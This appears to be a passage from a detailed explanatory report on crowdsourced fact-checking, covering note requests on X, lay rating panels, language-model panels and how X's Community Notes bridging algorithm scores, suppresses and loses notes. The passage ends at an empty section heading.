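X also has a button for requesting a Community Note. According to *Request a Note*, 1.7 million users made 5.9 million requests for notes on 2.4 million posts between July 2024 and May 2025. At the time, X alerted its most successful note writers only after a post had received five requests. Only 6.3% of these posts reached that number, although they attracted more than half of all requests.

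In a study of 98,685 English-language posts that had reached five requests, contributors had written at least one note on 53.6% of the posts, but the requests probably prompted few of these notes. Top writers wrote notes after the fifth request on only about 12% of the posts. The median fifth request came 13.4 hours after the post, while the median first note came after 8.2 hours, so writers had often started before any alert went out.

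As with the Grok queries, many requests concerned posts that may have been accurate. GPT-4.1 rated how misleading each post was from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.40 (0.41 for posts that received notes and 0.39 for those that didn't). The model's estimates matched the majority view of trained student raters on 80% of a test sample.

Note writers also had different priorities from the people making requests. Politics was the most common topic among the requested posts, but political posts had 29% lower odds of getting a note than other posts. Alerts seem to have changed this somewhat. Notes that top writers wrote after the fifth request were more likely to be on political posts and on posts that GPT-4.1 rated as misleading. Writers still rejected many of the requested posts.

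X has been testing a score for people who request notes. An alert takes fewer requests when they come from users with better records. This resembles Detective's approach and could make alerts faster. It could also favour people whose doubts match those of note writers and raters, so someone who often requests notes on neglected subjects might struggle to build a good record.

### Different signals find different posts

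Users often ask chatbots about posts for which nobody has requested a note. For *Asking Grok* (2026), Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs collected 169,137 prompts to Grok from March to May 2025, soon after it became available in public threads. Only 17.8% were requests to verify something, while others were for background information, help in an argument or a joke. Of the 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about, 11.2% had at least one request for a note and 4.9% had a proposed note.

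The overlap was larger for posts targeted by prompts asking for verification. About 10% of these posts had a proposed note, and 2.2% had one that raters approved. After adjusting for a post's topic, popularity and other characteristics, Bobek and colleagues found that these posts had 3.7 times the odds of getting an approved note. The number of prompts a post received predicted neither note requests nor approved notes.

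The timing and language of these verification prompts make them useful to a platform. The median prompt came about 6 hours after the post, roughly 4 hours before the median first note on posts that received one. About half were in languages other than English, so they could draw attention to claims that English-language checkers miss. Bobek and colleagues suggest using the prompts to direct note writers' attention, as X now does with its AI writers.

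But it would be hard to give each user a reliability score. In the sample, 76.8% of users prompted Grok only once. Some of them must have written other prompts that the sample missed, but a system like Detective needs several reactions from the same person to posts that experts have judged. It would have to use an average score for occasional users, and a group of partisans with new accounts could exploit that.

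### Choosing what to check

Reports, like the output of an error-prone classifier, are more useful for choosing which posts fact-checkers review than for deciding which posts are false. In the example at the start of this section, about 39 of every 100 posts that a typical user had reported would be false, compared with 5 of every 100 chosen at random.

Using reports only to choose which posts fact-checkers review doesn't remove the reports' bias. If organised partisans fill the review queue with their opponents' posts, every "false" label will fall on the opponents, even if the fact-checkers judge each post correctly, and false posts from the partisans' own side will go unchecked. Reports also miss falsehoods that everyone in a post's audience believes.

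To estimate how much misinformation it misses because nobody reports it, a platform would have to send fact-checkers a random sample of unreported posts. Collecting more reports would not provide this estimate.

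## Panels of ordinary people as raters

A lay panel can rate posts that nobody has reported. Partisans also find it harder to flood a panel than a reporting system, because they can't choose to rate only the posts they dislike. But panel members usually know no more about a post than any other reader. The case for panels therefore depends on whether averaging many unreliable judgements gives a more reliable one.

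### What averaging removes

In the best-known example, the statistician Francis Galton wrote in 1907 about a contest at a country fair to guess the weight of an ox. Sanderson and Tucker (2021) recount in *A Modest Ox* that nobody guessed correctly, but the average guess was only one pound off. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors mostly cancelled out.

Errors cancel only if raters make different ones. Let *s*² be the variance of one rating (the average squared size of its error), *r* the correlation between two raters' errors, and *n* the number of raters. The variance of the panel's mean is then:

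*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

This formula adds the variance *s*² for each rater to the shared part, *rs*², for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of raters, then divides the total by *n*².

If each rater's error has a variance *s*² of 1 and the correlation *r* between any two raters' errors is 0.1, the variance of the panel's average error falls from 1 for a single rater to 0.19 for ten and 0.136 for 25, but it never falls below 0.1. Ten raters with independent errors would do as well as a million of these. If most people in a population believe the same rumour about immigrants, adding raters only gives a more precise measure of that shared belief.

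Raters are likely to make the same errors when they judge misinformation. Sanderson and Tucker point out that people write some false stories to deceive readers, whereas an ox has no reason to hide its weight. A story that succeeds will mislead many raters in the same way.

### Headlines that Facebook had flagged

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online tasks. Facebook supplied 796 articles that its software had selected for features such as civic or health topics, signs of falsehood and wide sharing. The researchers randomly chose 207 of those that had working links and made a factual claim in the headline or opening sentence.

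Each participant saw the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and rated them on seven scales, such as how true, reliable and unbiased they were. They spent an average of 36 seconds on each article. Half of the participants also saw which website published each article. Three professional fact-checkers read and researched all 207 articles in full. All three chose the same verdict (true, misleading, false or unsure) for only 49% of the articles. Their numerical ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

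The researchers then simulated panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Among participants who saw the website's name, a panel of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, not significantly below 0.62. A panel of 22 reached 0.66, significantly above 0.62. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* that this comparison favours the panel, because Allen and colleagues compared the panel with the average of three fact-checkers but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to match because it contains less noise. If any two fact-checkers have a correlation of 0.62, a fourth would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the other three, which is higher than the panel of 22 achieved.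 Even 50 laypeople were slightly worse than another fact-checker at predicting a single fact-checker's ratings. That is still a good result for people who had read only a headline and a sentence.

The panels did best on clear cases. A panel of 26 would rate a random true article above a random untrue one at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had agreed on the verdicts for both, and 74% to 78% of the time for articles on which they had disagreed.

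### News less than three days old

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, tested panels on 135 popular articles from low-quality websites that leaned left, leaned right or had no clear leaning. About 90 Americans judged each article within 72 hours of its publication, often before any fact-check had appeared. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles in the same period, and the researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct.

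When the researchers took a panel's most common answer as its verdict, randomly chosen and politically balanced panels were right less than 63% of the time. Panels of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. A single fact-checker agreed with the other fact-checkers' most common answer 72.8% of the time. The researchers also trained programs to predict the fact-checkers' verdict from the panel's answers. The best two were right 68% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same articles.

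With only 135 articles, chance could explain some of these differences. Resnick and colleagues calculate that an accuracy of 65% on this many articles has a margin of error of about 8 points. The gap between the best programs and a single fact-checker is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. The gap of about 10 points for simple panels is more convincing, but its size is uncertain.

### Searching for evidence first

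Resnick and colleagues tested whether panels improve when their members do some research. Mechanical Turk workers rated how misleading each of 368 articles was, from 1 to 7. The articles all came from the Allen and Godel teams' collections. One group only read the article. A second group also had to search for supporting or contradicting evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group reviewed up to four links from the second group, including those most popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives.

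Each group supplied 54 ratings per article, divided equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists, who also searched for evidence, rated the same articles. The researchers measured how well panels of laypeople and panels of journalists predicted the ratings of a journalist outside the panel. This avoids the unequal comparison in the Allen study.

| | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
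|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per rating | $0.50 | $1 | $1 |
| Correlation of one layperson with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Laypeople needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Laypeople needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Laypeople needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

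Individuals did equally well whether they searched for themselves or reviewed other people's links, but large panels did better when everyone searched separately. The variance formula can explain this, because people who had read the same links agreed with each other more and probably shared more mistakes. Based on the published agreement figures, a panel of unlimited size would reach a correlation of about 0.77 with a single journalist if its members did their own searches, compared with 0.73 if they reviewed shared links. Three journalists reached 0.73.

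Part of the benefit of searching may have come from which workers stayed in the experiment. Only 28% of workers assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read, so the remaining searchers may have been more diligent.

Searching online can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, most of them on recently published articles. In the first, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true. In another, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false or misleading". Searching had about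 as large an effect when the articles were three to six months old.

The researchers suspect that people often run into data voids, topics on which a search engine returns mostly unreliable pages. The increase in belief was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality results. Different raters may find the same bad pages, and a larger panel would not cancel out the resulting errors. Resnick and colleagues warn that people who spread disinformation could plant such pages if platforms started to rely on panels.

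Both sets of findings can be right. Aslett and colleagues found that searching also increased belief in true articles from low-quality sources. If searching made people more trusting of true and false articles alike, their average ratings could still rank the articles correctly, which is mainly what a correlation measures. But a platform that labelled every article rated below a fixed cut-off would miss more false ones. The raters in the Resnick study had also passed a short quiz and had to supply a link, which may have made them search more carefully.

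### Why the experiments disagree

Sanderson and Tucker, who worked on the less favourable study, suggest that its articles were harder to judge because they all came from low-quality sites, whereas Facebook's set included mainstream news. But when Resnick and colleagues analysed 98 of the low-quality articles from the Godel study, panels of 19 or more laypeople still did better than three journalists. The choice of articles therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies.

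The age of the stories may matter more. The Godel panels judged stories within three days of publication, while participants in the Allen and Resnick studies judged articles that were weeks or months old. By then, other outlets might have corrected a false story, and some raters might have heard about the correction. None of the three studies isolated the effect of time by having similar panels rate the same articles both early and late.

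The studies also combined answers differently. The Allen and Resnick studies averaged ratings on detailed scales, while the simple panels in the Godel study used the most common answer. Unlike a vote, an average reflects how strongly people feel. If 13 people consider a story slightly more likely to be true than false and 12 are sure it is false, a vote labels it true, but an average leans towards false.

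The studies also used different professionals as the standard. Allen and colleagues hired three freelance fact-checkers, Godel and colleagues used six from major news outlets, and Resnick and colleagues used four journalists. In groups this small, one unusual person can noticeably change how hard the standard is to meet. Professionals also agree less about politics. In the Allen study, the correlation between fact-checkers' ratings was 0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on others, so a panel can look better on politics just because the professionals agree less.

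The experiments suggest that a small panel can roughly match one professional on articles that have been around for a while. The evidence is much weaker for the first few hours after publication, when a label could prevent the most exposure. Even in the Resnick study, collecting all 54 ratings for an article typically took 17 to 19 hours, although a smaller panel would have finished sooner.

Costs depend on the standard a platform wants to meet. At the 2020 rates of pay, rating 10,000 articles a day would cost about $3.3 million a year with ten people reading each headline, and about $58 million with 16 people searching for evidence on each article. Resnick and colleagues doubt that platforms could afford even $4 per item for individual posts, but a platform could have a news article rated once and apply the result to every post that links to it. Resnick and colleagues favour using panels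 for appeals, audits and training data, where speed matters less.

### Who sits on the panel

Political balance makes a panel more accurate when the two sides make opposite mistakes. Suppose the correct rating for a claim is 4 on a seven-point scale. If Democrats give it an average of 3 and Republicans an average of 5, a panel with equal numbers of each averages 4. If Republicans instead average 6, the panel averages 4.5. If both parties average 5, the panel averages 5 whatever its political make-up.

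Nobody has shown that partisan errors are equal and opposite. In the Allen study, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles. In the Resnick study's search task, seven liberals could match three journalists, while 18 conservatives could not match two. Liberals may have been better judges or shared the journalists' biases, and Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. The partisan difference was fairly modest, though. The average ratings of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.94 for two random panels of 18.

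Choosing better-informed raters saves money but may not improve a large panel much. Allen and colleagues needed about half as many raters to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement when they used only people with above-average political knowledge. With 26 raters, however, this selection made no significant difference, because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

Raters also differ in ways other than party. If trust in institutions divides people separately from politics, as *Two Fault Lines* suggests, a panel with equal numbers from each party could still consist mostly of people who trust health agencies, or mostly of people who don't. Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Community Notes*, cite earlier evidence that even crowds representative of the general population can have biases that limit their accuracy.

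Small groups are the most likely to be outvoted. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of 20 will include nobody from it about 36% of the time. When one panellist belongs to the group, that person has a twentieth of the influence, even if the claim is about the group and only that person recognises it as false. Allen and colleagues warn that majorities could certify falsehoods about minorities. They also note that the two main American parties are roughly equal in size, so their results may not hold in countries where one side is much larger.

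An organiser could recruit extra members from the affected group or report each group's ratings separately. Either way, someone must decide which groups matter for which claims. Paying people to rate assigned articles at least stops them from skipping the difficult ones. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) suggests that volunteer raters on X do skip them.

A panel's make-up also affects whether people accept its decisions. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a jury's decision and to rate the legitimacy of different kinds of jury. Experts generally scored higher than laypeople, and a computer algorithm scored lower than either. Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic lay jury. Lay juries came close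 to experts when they were larger, had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the content.

Some of these features do little to improve accuracy. With *s*² at 1 and *r* at 0.1, expanding a jury from 30 people to 3,000 reduces the variance only from 0.13 to just over 0.10, at a hundred times the cost. Discussion could correct some members' mistakes or spread one member's mistake to the rest.

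### Panels made of language models

Recent research still finds that averaged lay ratings are informative. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowd workers' average ratings of statements rose with the grades given by both PolitiFact and RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian fact-checking organisation. A newer question is whether copies of a language model could replace the human raters.

Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, compared human panels with panels simulated by language models on 70 political and social statements from 2022. They gave 50 simulated raters the ages, politics and other characteristics of real participants in an earlier study. Ten simulated raters judged each statement after choosing from web pages that the human participants had found. When "half true" was counted as true, the human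 panels matched the experts on 62 statements. Panels based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B matched them on 67, and panels based on two other small models matched them on 62 and 63.

The people agreed little with one another, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, yet averaging their ratings gave the right answer 89% of the time. The Llama raters' agreement was 0.88, so using ten of them probably added little to using one. Costabile and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of lower bias, but raters can also be consistent because they all make the same mistake. A difference of five statements is small, and the models' training text may have included the experts' verdicts.

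Tests outside fact-checking suggest that copies of one model share many errors. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), groups of people became much better at recognising emotions as the groups grew, while groups of GPT-4o raters improved only slightly on one test and not at all on another.

Combining different models should help more, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) had eleven models vote on how to label various kinds of text. Their majority vote was usually among the most accurate options, but when the models sorted news articles by topic, three of them did better on their own than the majority vote.

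## How bridging turns users' ratings into a label

Raters in Community Notes choose what to rate, unlike members of a lay panel. If X simply averaged their ratings, the side with more raters would decide which notes appear. Birdwatch, Twitter's first version of the system, chose notes by majority vote. Lloyd and colleagues report that X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube now use bridging instead. Only X publishes its code and data, so most of the research is about X.

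### The rating model

Raters call a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings with this equation:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ)

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *i*ₙ is the note's general helpfulness, and *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who calls nearly everything helpful. The positions of the rater and the note on an axis are *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

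The algorithm uses no data on raters' politics. It places raters close together on an axis if they tend to rate the same notes alike. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared this axis with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it lines up with left and right.

The algorithm minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values, which is five times as heavy for general helpfulness as for positions. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and a note's general helpfulness mainly reflects the support that viewpoint doesn't explain. X repeats the calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

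### A popular note that fails

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a *μ* of 0.17 for X's full dataset. Suppose *μ* is close to that, at 0.2, and every rater has a leniency of zero. Camp A is at +1 on the axis and camp B is at −1. Two notes each get ratings from 80 people in camp A and 20 in camp B.

| | Partisan note | Cross-camp note |
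|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from camp A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| "Helpful" ratings from camp B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| All "helpful" ratings | 78 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Note's position (*f*ₙ) | 0.425 | 0.05 |
| General helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | 0.325 | 0.50 |

If we ignore the penalty for now, the note's position is half the gap between the two camps' averages, and its general helpfulness is the midpoint of those averages minus *μ*. The partisan note's averages are 0.95 and 0.10, so its position is 0.425 and its general helpfulness is 0.525 − 0.2 = 0.325. The equation then gives 0.2 + 0.325 + 0.425 = 0.95 for a rater in camp A and 0.2 + 0.325 − 0.425 = 0.10 for a rater in camp B, which match the camps' averages.

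Under X's main rule, a note needs a general helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5. The partisan note fails although more people liked it, and adding more supporters from camp A wouldn't change that. If 800 people from that camp rated it instead of 80, with the same 95% approval, 93% of all ratings would be "helpful" but the note's general helpfulness would still be 0.325.

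### Why a note also needs many ratings

The penalty makes the threshold harder to reach for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that its effect is like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit at all. If *k* is the number of real ratings, the formula is:

score = unpenalised helpfulness × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

With 100 ratings, the cross-camp note's score falls from 0.50 to 0.46, so it still passes. At the same level of support, it would need at least 36 ratings to pass. A note with only ten ratings, five from each camp, would pass if all ten were "helpful" but fail if one were "not helpful".

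This protects X from displaying a note just because a handful of early raters liked it. It also holds back notes that people would probably approve. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undisplayed notes that met all the other requirements of the main rule, and found that about a third would pass if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. But among those notes that were at least 180 days old, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

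Because the score is a kind of average, an extra "helpful" rating can remove a note from display. Suppose the overall mean and a rater's leniency and closeness to the note account for 0.7 of the rating. A "helpful" rating, worth 1, then leaves only 0.3 as evidence of general helpfulness. If the note's score is exactly 0.40, this rating pulls it below the threshold.

### Safeguards around the threshold

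When a note reaches the threshold, its "helpful" ratings must also outnumber its "not helpful" ratings by a large enough margin. X then waits at least 30 minutes before displaying the note, according to documentation it updated in March 2025, and the note can gather more ratings in that time. If a separate program predicts that the note will later lose its status, X can hold it for up to 180 minutes. The program checks whether ratings arrived in a sudden burst and how people have rated other notes on the same post. It can only delay a note, since the main calculation still decides the outcome.

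According to Truong and colleagues, X's algorithm also ignores a user's ratings unless at least two-thirds of them match the notes' eventual status. A note's status can change for two weeks after the note is written, and then X locks it.

Notes can now be displayed without reaching the 0.40 threshold. X has added models for particular topics and groups of users, and since late 2025 another model, the Gaussian scorer, can approve notes with fewer ratings. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the main model, only 59% of the notes X displayed between November 2025 and August 2026 met both of that model's conditions. Some of the others may have fallen short because of errors in the reconstruction.

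### Agreement and truth

General helpfulness measures the support for a note that its political position doesn't explain, and the calculation doesn't check the note against evidence. The partisan note in the example could be a smear that camp B rightly rejects or an accurate, well-sourced correction of a rumour that camp B believes, and identical ratings would give the same result. A false note passes easily if both camps share the mistake. Raters also judge helpfulness, not just accuracy, so they may reject a true note because it is irrelevant or because they think the post doesn't need one.

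A missing note is also hard to interpret because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so Community Notes has no public equivalent of a fact-checker's "true". A post without a note may be accurate, or nobody may have written a note, or raters may have disagreed about it, or too few people may have rated it. A developer who used notes as training labels and treated every post without one as accurate would teach a classifier to pass many false posts.

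### Helpful notes that never appear

To test the algorithm, researchers need to know how helpful each note really is, which nobody can observe on X. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes and raters with known characteristics and ran X's code on the simulated ratings. When all 2,000 simulated raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the notes it should have displayed.

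Most people on X never see most notes. A larger simulation copied the real pattern of participation, with ratings for fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of rater and note. In the main results, the algorithm suppressed more than 40% of the deserving notes, although the paper elsewhere gives 30–40% for the simplest case. Suppression exceeded 80% when raters varied a lot in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those displayed fell short of the standard.

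These numbers make the errors seem more serious than they were, because the simulation used a strict cutoff. A note should have appeared if its true helpfulness was at least 0.40, so one at 0.39 that appeared and one at 0.41 that didn't both counted as errors. In the simplest case, the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. The larger simulation also gave notes a wider range of helpfulness, so missing ratings may not explain the whole increase in suppression. On the other hand, the simulated raters followed the algorithm's own equation, and real people are unlikely to follow it as closely.

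In the simulation, when raters mostly rated notes from their own side, more deserving notes went undisplayed and more of the displayed notes were undeserving. Both problems shrank when raters mostly rated notes from the other side. Showing people more notes from the other side might therefore help, if they could be persuaded to rate them fairly.

Real volunteers may also avoid notes that take work to judge. Wack and colleagues asked 382 survey participants how plausible the claims were in 2,250 vaccine-related posts with proposed notes, and how hard the claims would be to check. Notes on the harder claims were significantly less likely to appear. The researchers suspect that raters skip these notes because of the effort. A note with too few ratings isn't shown, even if everyone who rates it approves. Their data fit this explanation, but they didn't observe anyone deciding whether to rate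 a note. If they are right, the system works best on the falsehoods that readers need least help to recognise.

### The most active raters

In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. In a subset of notes on posts by identifiable Republicans and Democrats, the busiest raters were the most one-sided. They also kept returning to notes about the same people.

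The researchers then re-ran X's algorithm without the most active raters. When they removed ten people, 4,587 of 152,565 notes (3%) lost their displayed status. When they removed 10,000 people, less than 1% of all raters, the set of notes rated "not helpful" changed too. Of the notes with that rating before or after the removal, only 69% had it both times.

Ten people have a lot of influence by this measure, but they did not necessarily push through 4,587 bad notes. Removing ratings leaves notes with less evidence, and some near the threshold would have failed for that reason alone. Nudo and colleagues also switched off the two-week lock so that old notes could change status, which makes the system look less stable than it is in practice. *Two Fault Lines* still raises a related concern that a small core of heavy raters may shape the axis itself, and so what counts as agreement across it.

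### Notes that disappear

Showing a note publicly changes who rates it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 notes that appeared between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note became public. People who had usually agreed with the note's writer became more supportive, while those who had usually disagreed became more negative. The negative ratings seem to have contributed substantially to notes losing their helpful status.

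Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics, from posts by influential accounts, and from posts by left-leaning authors. Some of these notes may have deserved to disappear, since early raters can approve a poor note before its critics see it. The study can't distinguish these cases from accurate notes that disappeared because of a partisan backlash. After the study period, X updated its program for predicting which notes will lose their status, so the current rate may be different.

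Organised campaigns can have a similar effect. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note correcting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note was rated helpful about three hours after the post. The poster then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and it lost its status after about a day. The timing suggests that the subscribers were responsible, but doesn't prove it. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and one other.

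In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a small coordinated minority could suppress helpful notes with one political slant while other notes appeared as usual. X filters raters by comparing their ratings with the eventual outcome, so once a group is large enough to change the outcome, its members look reliable and the filter no longer removes them.

### A second division

*Two Fault Lines* found a second division among raters, apparently over trust in institutions, which X's model can't record separately because it gives each rater a single position. The researchers fitted the model with more axes and tested how well it predicted ratings they had held back. A second axis reduced the typical error by 6%, and a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. Positions learned from ratings on eight other topics also helped predict how people would rate notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine, so the second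 axis doesn't seem to be a by-product of particular topics.

Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically, X displayed 71.5% of those that caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

Adding the second axis to X's model would not by itself get these notes displayed, because their general helpfulness is low in both versions. Some may be worse notes. X would have to choose between requiring agreement across both divisions, which would display fewer notes, and accepting agreement across either, which would display more. If the second axis measures trust in institutions, the stricter rule would give people who distrust health agencies more power to block notes about vaccines.

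### Pressure to agree

In September 2022, X began scoring raters on how often they matched a note's eventual status. New contributors need a good enough score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this encourages people to guess the outcome. Their model of a rater's choice is:

submitted rating = *ρ* × own opinion + (1 − *ρ*) × expected outcome

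If a rater thinks a note is worthless (0) but expects it to succeed (1), and *ρ* is 0.6, they submit a rating of 0.4. A note could then appear to have support from the other camp when some raters in that camp were only protecting their scores.

The data offer some support for this. After the change, the share of raters on the smaller side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between their closeness to a note and their rating of it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of posts whose first note eventually succeeded rose from 6.2% to 19.9% on uncontroversial topics, but only from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial ones.

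However, X loosened its definition of helpfulness at about the same time, and notes became visible worldwide that December. One would also expect a weaker link between viewpoint and ratings if people had become fairer. The study found that established raters shifted more than newcomers, which fits the idea of pressure to conform, but it can't show why any of them changed.

### Proposed changes

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of by how often they agree with the result, so a person who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep their influence. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each person's ratings typically fall from its predictions, and fits the model again with more weight on the people with smaller errors. The weight is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so someone whose typical error is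 0.2 gets four times the weight of someone whose typical error is 0.4.

In a test on X's data, this reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%, and the median error by 28%. But the method might give committed partisans more weight, because someone who approves every note from their own side and rejects every note from the other is very easy to predict. Predicting ratings better also doesn't necessarily mean identifying accurate notes better.

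In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose something closer to a measure of judgement, an extra value for each rater that reflects how strongly their ratings respond to a note's quality. They report that this is a stable trait, and aim to use it to reach decisions with fewer ratings and make manipulation harder. The model still infers quality from other people's ratings, so if a whole community were wrong about a subject, its members would still get high values.

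Laprevotte's proposal keeps X's estimates of the raters but replaces the threshold with a comparison with past notes. It describes the evidence for a note with eight numbers, four from each camp: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. To qualify, a new note must have evidence at least as strong on all eight numbers as that of at least five notes X has already displayed. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and it can't qualify if any rejected note had evidence at least as strong on all eight. Finally, the note must still qualify after one more strongly negative rating.

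Laprevotte replayed this rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It approved 75% of the notes that X had displayed and another 35,945 that X had not. When the rule and X both approved a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from people X had shown notes at random, who are less likely to have come to a note with a grievance. They rated the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X displayed.

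About a third of the additions would no longer have qualified on the evidence available when X locked their status. Rechecking notes until that point would leave 22,351 additions with a helpful rate of 91.0%, about the same as X's own. The proposal would make it harder for a coordinated group to suppress a note but easier to promote one. Loosening X's Gaussian scorer is a simpler change and might work as well, since it added notes that scored about two points higher than those from the precedent rule.

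Bridging compares a new note's rating pattern with those of earlier notes, regardless of their subject. A false note that once won support from both camps could therefore help a new note on an unrelated subject qualify.

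## What crowdsourced notes cover, miss and get wrong

A bridging algorithm can choose good notes and still leave most misinformation unmarked. Accuracy is the share of notes that are correct, while coverage is the share of misinformation that gets a note. Speed also matters, because a correct note may appear after most people have seen the post. A system may also serve some topics or languages much better than others. The evidence on accuracy is fairly encouraging, but it doesn't show how complete, fast or even the coverage is.

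### Accuracy

Medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines for a 2024 study in the journal *JAMA* and judged 97% of them accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites this as evidence that notes can be high quality. If the sample was random, the margin of error is two or three percentage points.

The sample is favourable, though, because raters had approved every note in it. X displays only about one note in ten, and requiring approval from people who usually disagree should remove many of the bad ones. Wack and colleagues found that raters also seem to avoid notes on claims that are hard to check. For vaccine notes, writers and raters can consult a large medical literature. The 97% figure may not apply to notes about a shooting that happened an hour ago, and it doesn't apply to the nine in ten notes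 that X never displays.

An accurate note can also appear under an accurate post. Mantzarlis found that in the month before the midterms, many of Meta's notes added unnecessary context or an opinion rather than checking a fact. If a developer labelled every post with a note as misinformation, some of the classifier's training labels would be wrong, even if every statement in the notes was true.

Notes that are never displayed can also mislead people. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that wrongly said an MSNBC video of a large crowd in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. The video showed a "No Kings" protest in October 2025.

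### Accurate notes that stay hidden

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a group that campaigns for platforms to spend more on safety, looked at X posts with election claims that independent fact-checkers had found false or misleading. It included only posts for which contributors had proposed at least one note. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Elon Musk says X users fight falsehoods* (2024), 229 of the 283 posts had a proposed note with accurate, relevant context, but X displayed such a note on only 20 of them.

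In this sample, contributors usually wrote an accurate note, but the system then failed to display it. Accurate notes stayed hidden on 209 of the 283 posts, which is 74% of all the posts but 91% of those that had an accurate note. Researchers sometimes misquote this result as showing that 74% of accurate notes failed.

Strong evidence doesn't always produce agreement. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a June 2026 rumour that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. County records contradicted it, the Associated Press explained how its data feed worked, and a federal prosecutor looked into it and found nothing. Contributors wrote fifty notes about the rumour, but X displayed none of them.

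### How many false posts get a note

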